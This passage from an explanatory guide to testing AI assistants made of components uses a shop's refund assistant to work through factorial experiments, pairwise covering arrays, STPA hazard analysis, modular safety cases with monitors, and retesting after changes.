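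The size of an interaction depends on what the tester counts as "no interaction". Each change multiplies the harmful rate by 1.5, so a tester who expects effects to multiply would predict 4.5% for both changes together, while one who expects them to add would predict 4%. The choice hardly matters here, because the combined rate of 9% is far above both predictions. If the combined rate had been 4.5%, the first tester would report no interaction and the second a small one.

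The main cost is the number of conversations. With n messages per version, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is about

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) / n]

where p₁ to p₄ are the four rates. At 100 messages per version, the margin is about 8 points, which is too wide to detect an interaction of 5. The shop would need about 500 per version, or 2,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same messages for all four versions can reduce this number somewhat.

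Published experiments are often much smaller. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), a game-playing agent won three of ten games in its simplest version and six of ten with a library of skills added. The paper's statistical test gave p ≈ 0.37, so a gap this large would be common even if the skills did nothing. About 42 games per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between win rates of 30% and 60%.

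Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran a larger factorial experiment. Their agent translates theorems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, a language that a computer can check. They switched three tools on and off in all eight combinations, with 400 theorems each. One tool searches for definitions, one reports errors from Lean's compiler, and one asks a specialised translation model for a draft. With the translation tool off, the shares of faithful translations were:

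| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No error reports | 19.75% | 33.00% |
| Error reports | 61.25% | 62.00% |

Search adds 13.25 points without error reports but only 0.75 points with them, an interaction of −12.5 points. The error reports already give the agent most of what it would learn from searching. An ablation test on the version with both tools would therefore show almost no benefit from search.

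The 19.75% came from a single attempt at each theorem, while the other versions were agents that could keep trying, so this comparison may exaggerate the overlap. With the translation tool on, all four versions were agents, and the interaction was still −9.75 points.

A factorial experiment covers only the changes that the tester thinks to include and can switch on and off. The shop can switch its retriever and prompt this way, but not the parts inside a supplier's filter. The number of versions also doubles with each added component. *More Is Not Always Better* tested five components in 32 versions, and ten components would need 1,024.

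A factorial experiment may not always be necessary. On one benchmark in the same paper, the separate effects of the five components explained 91.6% of the variation in scores, and a formula that also included every pair predicted new combinations less well than one with the separate effects alone. So the shop can reasonably save factorial experiments for changes it has reason to think will interact, such as two that affect the same text or payment.

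### Covering every pair of versions

Suppose other retailers can buy the shop's software and choose among three versions of each of its ten components. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible configurations. Testing them all at one per day would take more than 160 years.

Pairwise testing makes a more modest demand, which is that every version of each component appears at least once with every version of each other component. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a formula for the number of combinations to cover. For n components with v versions each, taken t at a time, it is

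vᵗ × n! / (t! (n − t)!)

For pairs, t is 2. Ten components with three versions each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of versions, for a total of 405 combinations. One configuration covers 45 of them, so nine configurations would be enough if no two covered the same combination. Some overlap is unavoidable, and the smallest possible set has 14 configurations, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019).

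A smaller case shows how such a set works. Three components with two versions each have eight configurations, and these four cover every pair:

| Retriever | Model | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old | A | Short |
| Old | B | Long |
| New | A | Long |
| New | B | Short |

Any two columns include all four combinations of their versions. If the new retriever fails when combined with model B, the last row will reveal it. The table will miss the failure if it also requires the long prompt, because no row combines all three.

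In ordinary software, one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, cite fault reports from several projects in which testing all pairs would have found over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. The figure for pairs ranges from 50% to 97% in the studies that LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* draws on. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had never seen a fault that needed seven conditions at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that covering pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six for strong assurance. Even covering triples takes many more tests than covering pairs. Ten components with three versions each have 3,240 triples, which need at least 27 configurations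 to cover.

Retailers may also have to avoid some combinations, for instance if one model can't use a certain refund tool. Qin and colleagues describe a small system with 36 configurations, two of them forbidden. Nine of the remaining 34 cover every permitted pair. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) explains that forbidden pairs make the problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, testers of larger systems use approximate methods and accept a set that may be slightly larger than necessary.

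### Does pairwise testing work for learned components?

These percentages may not apply to a language model. A bug in ordinary code usually appears every time its conditions are met, so one run per configuration may be enough. If a model and retriever together give harmful answers in 9% of conversations, a single conversation will miss the problem 91% of the time. The tester needs 32 conversations per configuration for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, and many more to show that the rate is unusually high.

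The pattern in ordinary software probably also reflects how people write code, since most decisions in a program depend on one or two conditions. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* notes that a neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data, not on written decisions. It mentions a fatal self-driving car crash that involved four factors together: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. *TestifAI* (2026) says that earlier uses of covering sets in deep learning aimed for varied tests and did not predict how the conditions would interact.

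However, NIST cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and others in which tests covering every combination of three conditions found every type of fault in an automated driving system, while random testing and a search-based method did not always do so. NIST recommends covering combinations of five to seven input conditions for autonomous systems. This seems a sensible way to find gaps in a set of tests, but passing every test justifies less confidence than it would in ordinary software.

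The shop can use the idea even if it has only one configuration. It could list conditions that vary between conversations, such as the customer's language, the type of product, whether the order number is missing and whether the refund exceeds £100, and check which pairs of them its saved tests include. It might find that no test has a French-speaking customer asking for a large refund. NIST has a tool that does this check without access to the model, but the tool can't find conditions that nobody listed.

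### Working down from hazards

Pairwise testing treats a clash between two greeting messages the same as one that lets a stranger collect refunds. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harms to be prevented. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the 1986 experiment with 27 missile programs, developed it at MIT for systems where accidents can happen even when every part works as intended.

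The shop first writes down the losses it wants to prevent and the situations that could lead to them. One loss is paying money it doesn't owe, which could happen if it refunds the same order twice. Next, it draws a diagram of who or what sends commands to each component and what information comes back. The model sends refund requests to the shop's code, the code forwards them to the refund tool, and a confirmation returns to the model.

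The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA uses four categories:

| Category | Example for the shop |
|---|---|
| The command is missing when it is needed | A customer with a cracked kettle gets no refund |
| The command is given when it shouldn't be | The assistant refunds an order on day 45 |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A refund goes out before staff have verified a change of bank account |
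| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | A temporary block on refunds ends while staff are still investigating a fraud |

Finally, the shop looks for ways each of these could happen. Suppose the tool pays a £40 refund, but a network fault loses the confirmation. The model has no record of the payment, so it requests another refund when the customer writes again, and the tool pays it. The tool has followed its specification, and the model has responded reasonably to the information it had. The shop can prevent the second payment by having its code check the payment records before each refund. It can also use the analysis to write a specific test that deletes the confirmation and counts the payments.

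STPA would also be a good way to find the two agents that can together pay a stranger, since the analysts ask who can change the account before a refund. For an assistant of this size, the work might take a few people several days. They need to understand the whole design, including what each supplier's component sends and receives, but they don't need the components' code or parameters. They can still overlook a loss, or a connection they don't know about, and the analysis doesn't estimate how often anything will happen.

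To get numbers, the shop can work backwards from a requirement for the whole assistant. Suppose it wants wrongful refunds in no more than 0.1% of refund conversations, and its records show that 5% of them come from customers who aren't entitled to one. If m is the share of those customers for whom the model requests a refund anyway, and c is the share of those mistaken requests that the shop's code fails to stop, the requirement is

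5% × m × c ≤ 0.1%

If the code misses 20% of the mistaken requests, the model may make mistakes with up to 10% of these customers. The shop has to measure the 20% on requests that the model actually gets wrong, because the code may be worst at catching those. If the shop can't measure this, it can assume that the code catches none of them, which lowers the model's limit to 2%.

To show that m is below 2%, the shop needs about 150 test conversations with customers who aren't entitled to a refund, all without a mistake. Supporting the 0.1% figure directly would take about 3,000 random refund conversations. The smaller test is possible because the shop already knows how common customers who aren't entitled to a refund are, but it covers only this kind of wrongful refund and would miss a £400 payment to someone owed £40.

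### Assumptions and monitors

The 2% limit is valid only while no more than 5% of refund conversations come from customers who aren't entitled to a refund. If a website publishes a trick for getting free kettles, that share could double, and so could the number of wrongful refunds. This could happen without the shop changing any component, and every old test result would still be correct.

A modular safety case records such assumptions. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a modular one, each component has its own part of the argument, which states what the component achieves, the evidence for this, and the assumptions the evidence depends on. For each assumption, the integrator then either shows that the rest of the system makes it true, as a car maker does with a supplier's part, or sets up a monitor to check it in use.

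| Evidence | Assumption | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever finds the right policy for 95% of test questions | Customers write in English | A language detector sends other messages to staff |
| The model follows the policy when it receives the right page | There is only one current page per policy | The document system rejects a second page on the same policy |
| The refund tool passed its tests | Every request has a new reference number | The shop's code stops repeated numbers |
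| The model makes mistakes with fewer than 2% of customers who aren't entitled to a refund | They account for no more than 5% of refund conversations | Staff review a random sample every week |

The first three monitors are a few lines of code or an existing product. The fourth needs people, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose staff review 200 refund conversations a week and raise an alarm if at least 17 come from customers who aren't entitled to a refund. At the assumed rate of 5%, they will find 10 such conversations a week on average and raise a false alarm about once in 40 weeks. If the rate rises to 10%, each week's review has about an 80% chance of raising the alarm. A larger sample would be more accurate but take more staff time. The review also raises privacy questions, because staff have to read customers' messages.

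A random sample of conversations is good for measuring a rate but may contain few unusual ones. Resaro suggests also collecting live questions that differ as much as possible from those in the original tests, and writing reference answers for them. This could show, for instance, that customers have started asking about a product that didn't exist when the shop wrote its tests.

The shop also has to decide in advance what to do after an alarm. It could send all refund requests to staff until someone has repeated the tests.

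Some assumptions can't be monitored this way. Suppose the safety case assumes that the two input filters rarely miss the same attack. When both miss one, neither raises an alarm, so the shop's logs show an ordinary message. The shop can estimate the joint miss rate only by sending test attacks or having people read messages that passed both filters. Monitors also give no warning about an assumption that nobody wrote down, and even a very long safety case can leave out a crucial one.

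### What to retest after a change

IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model, system prompt or connection to another service, and running a smaller selection for routine reviews. A shop that updates its help pages daily can't practically rerun every test after each edit, though that would be safest.

When a component changes, the shop can decide what to retest by following that component's output. It retests the component, then the connections to everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and then the whole assistant. It also reviews every assumption that mentions the component, and repeats the relevant part of the hazard analysis if the assistant can now do something new.

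| Change | Component tests | Tests of joined components | End-to-end tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One help page | The retriever, on questions about that page | The model with the new page | A small selection |
| Retriever | The retriever | The model's replies and refund requests with the new passages | All |
| System prompt | The prompt, by ablation | Refund requests, and the output filter on the new replies | All |
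| Model | The model | Everything that sends it information or uses its output | All |
| Refund tool | The refund tool | Requests from the shop's code and confirmations to the model | All that involve refunds |

A new retriever doesn't require retesting the input filter, which finishes before the search begins. The model is different because it receives information from almost every component and affects most of the others. The refund tool sends its confirmation back to the model, so a change to either can affect the other.

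A new model also makes old ablation results unreliable. In *More Is Not Always Better*, researchers gave a tool-using agent an extra instruction to review its own work after each step. The agent's score fell from 0.284 to 0.212 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's scores come from a single run of 100 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a team that removed a component because it lowered the old model's score should retest that component with the new model.

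If a fourth retriever becomes available for the retailers' version of the product, it has to be tested with all three versions of each of the nine other components, which makes 27 new pairs. Three new configurations can cover them all, one with the first version of every other component, one with the second and one with the third.

The rule works only if the shop knows something has changed. If the component's new answers no longer match the saved ones and the supplier can't explain why, the shop should treat the component as a new version and retest accordingly.
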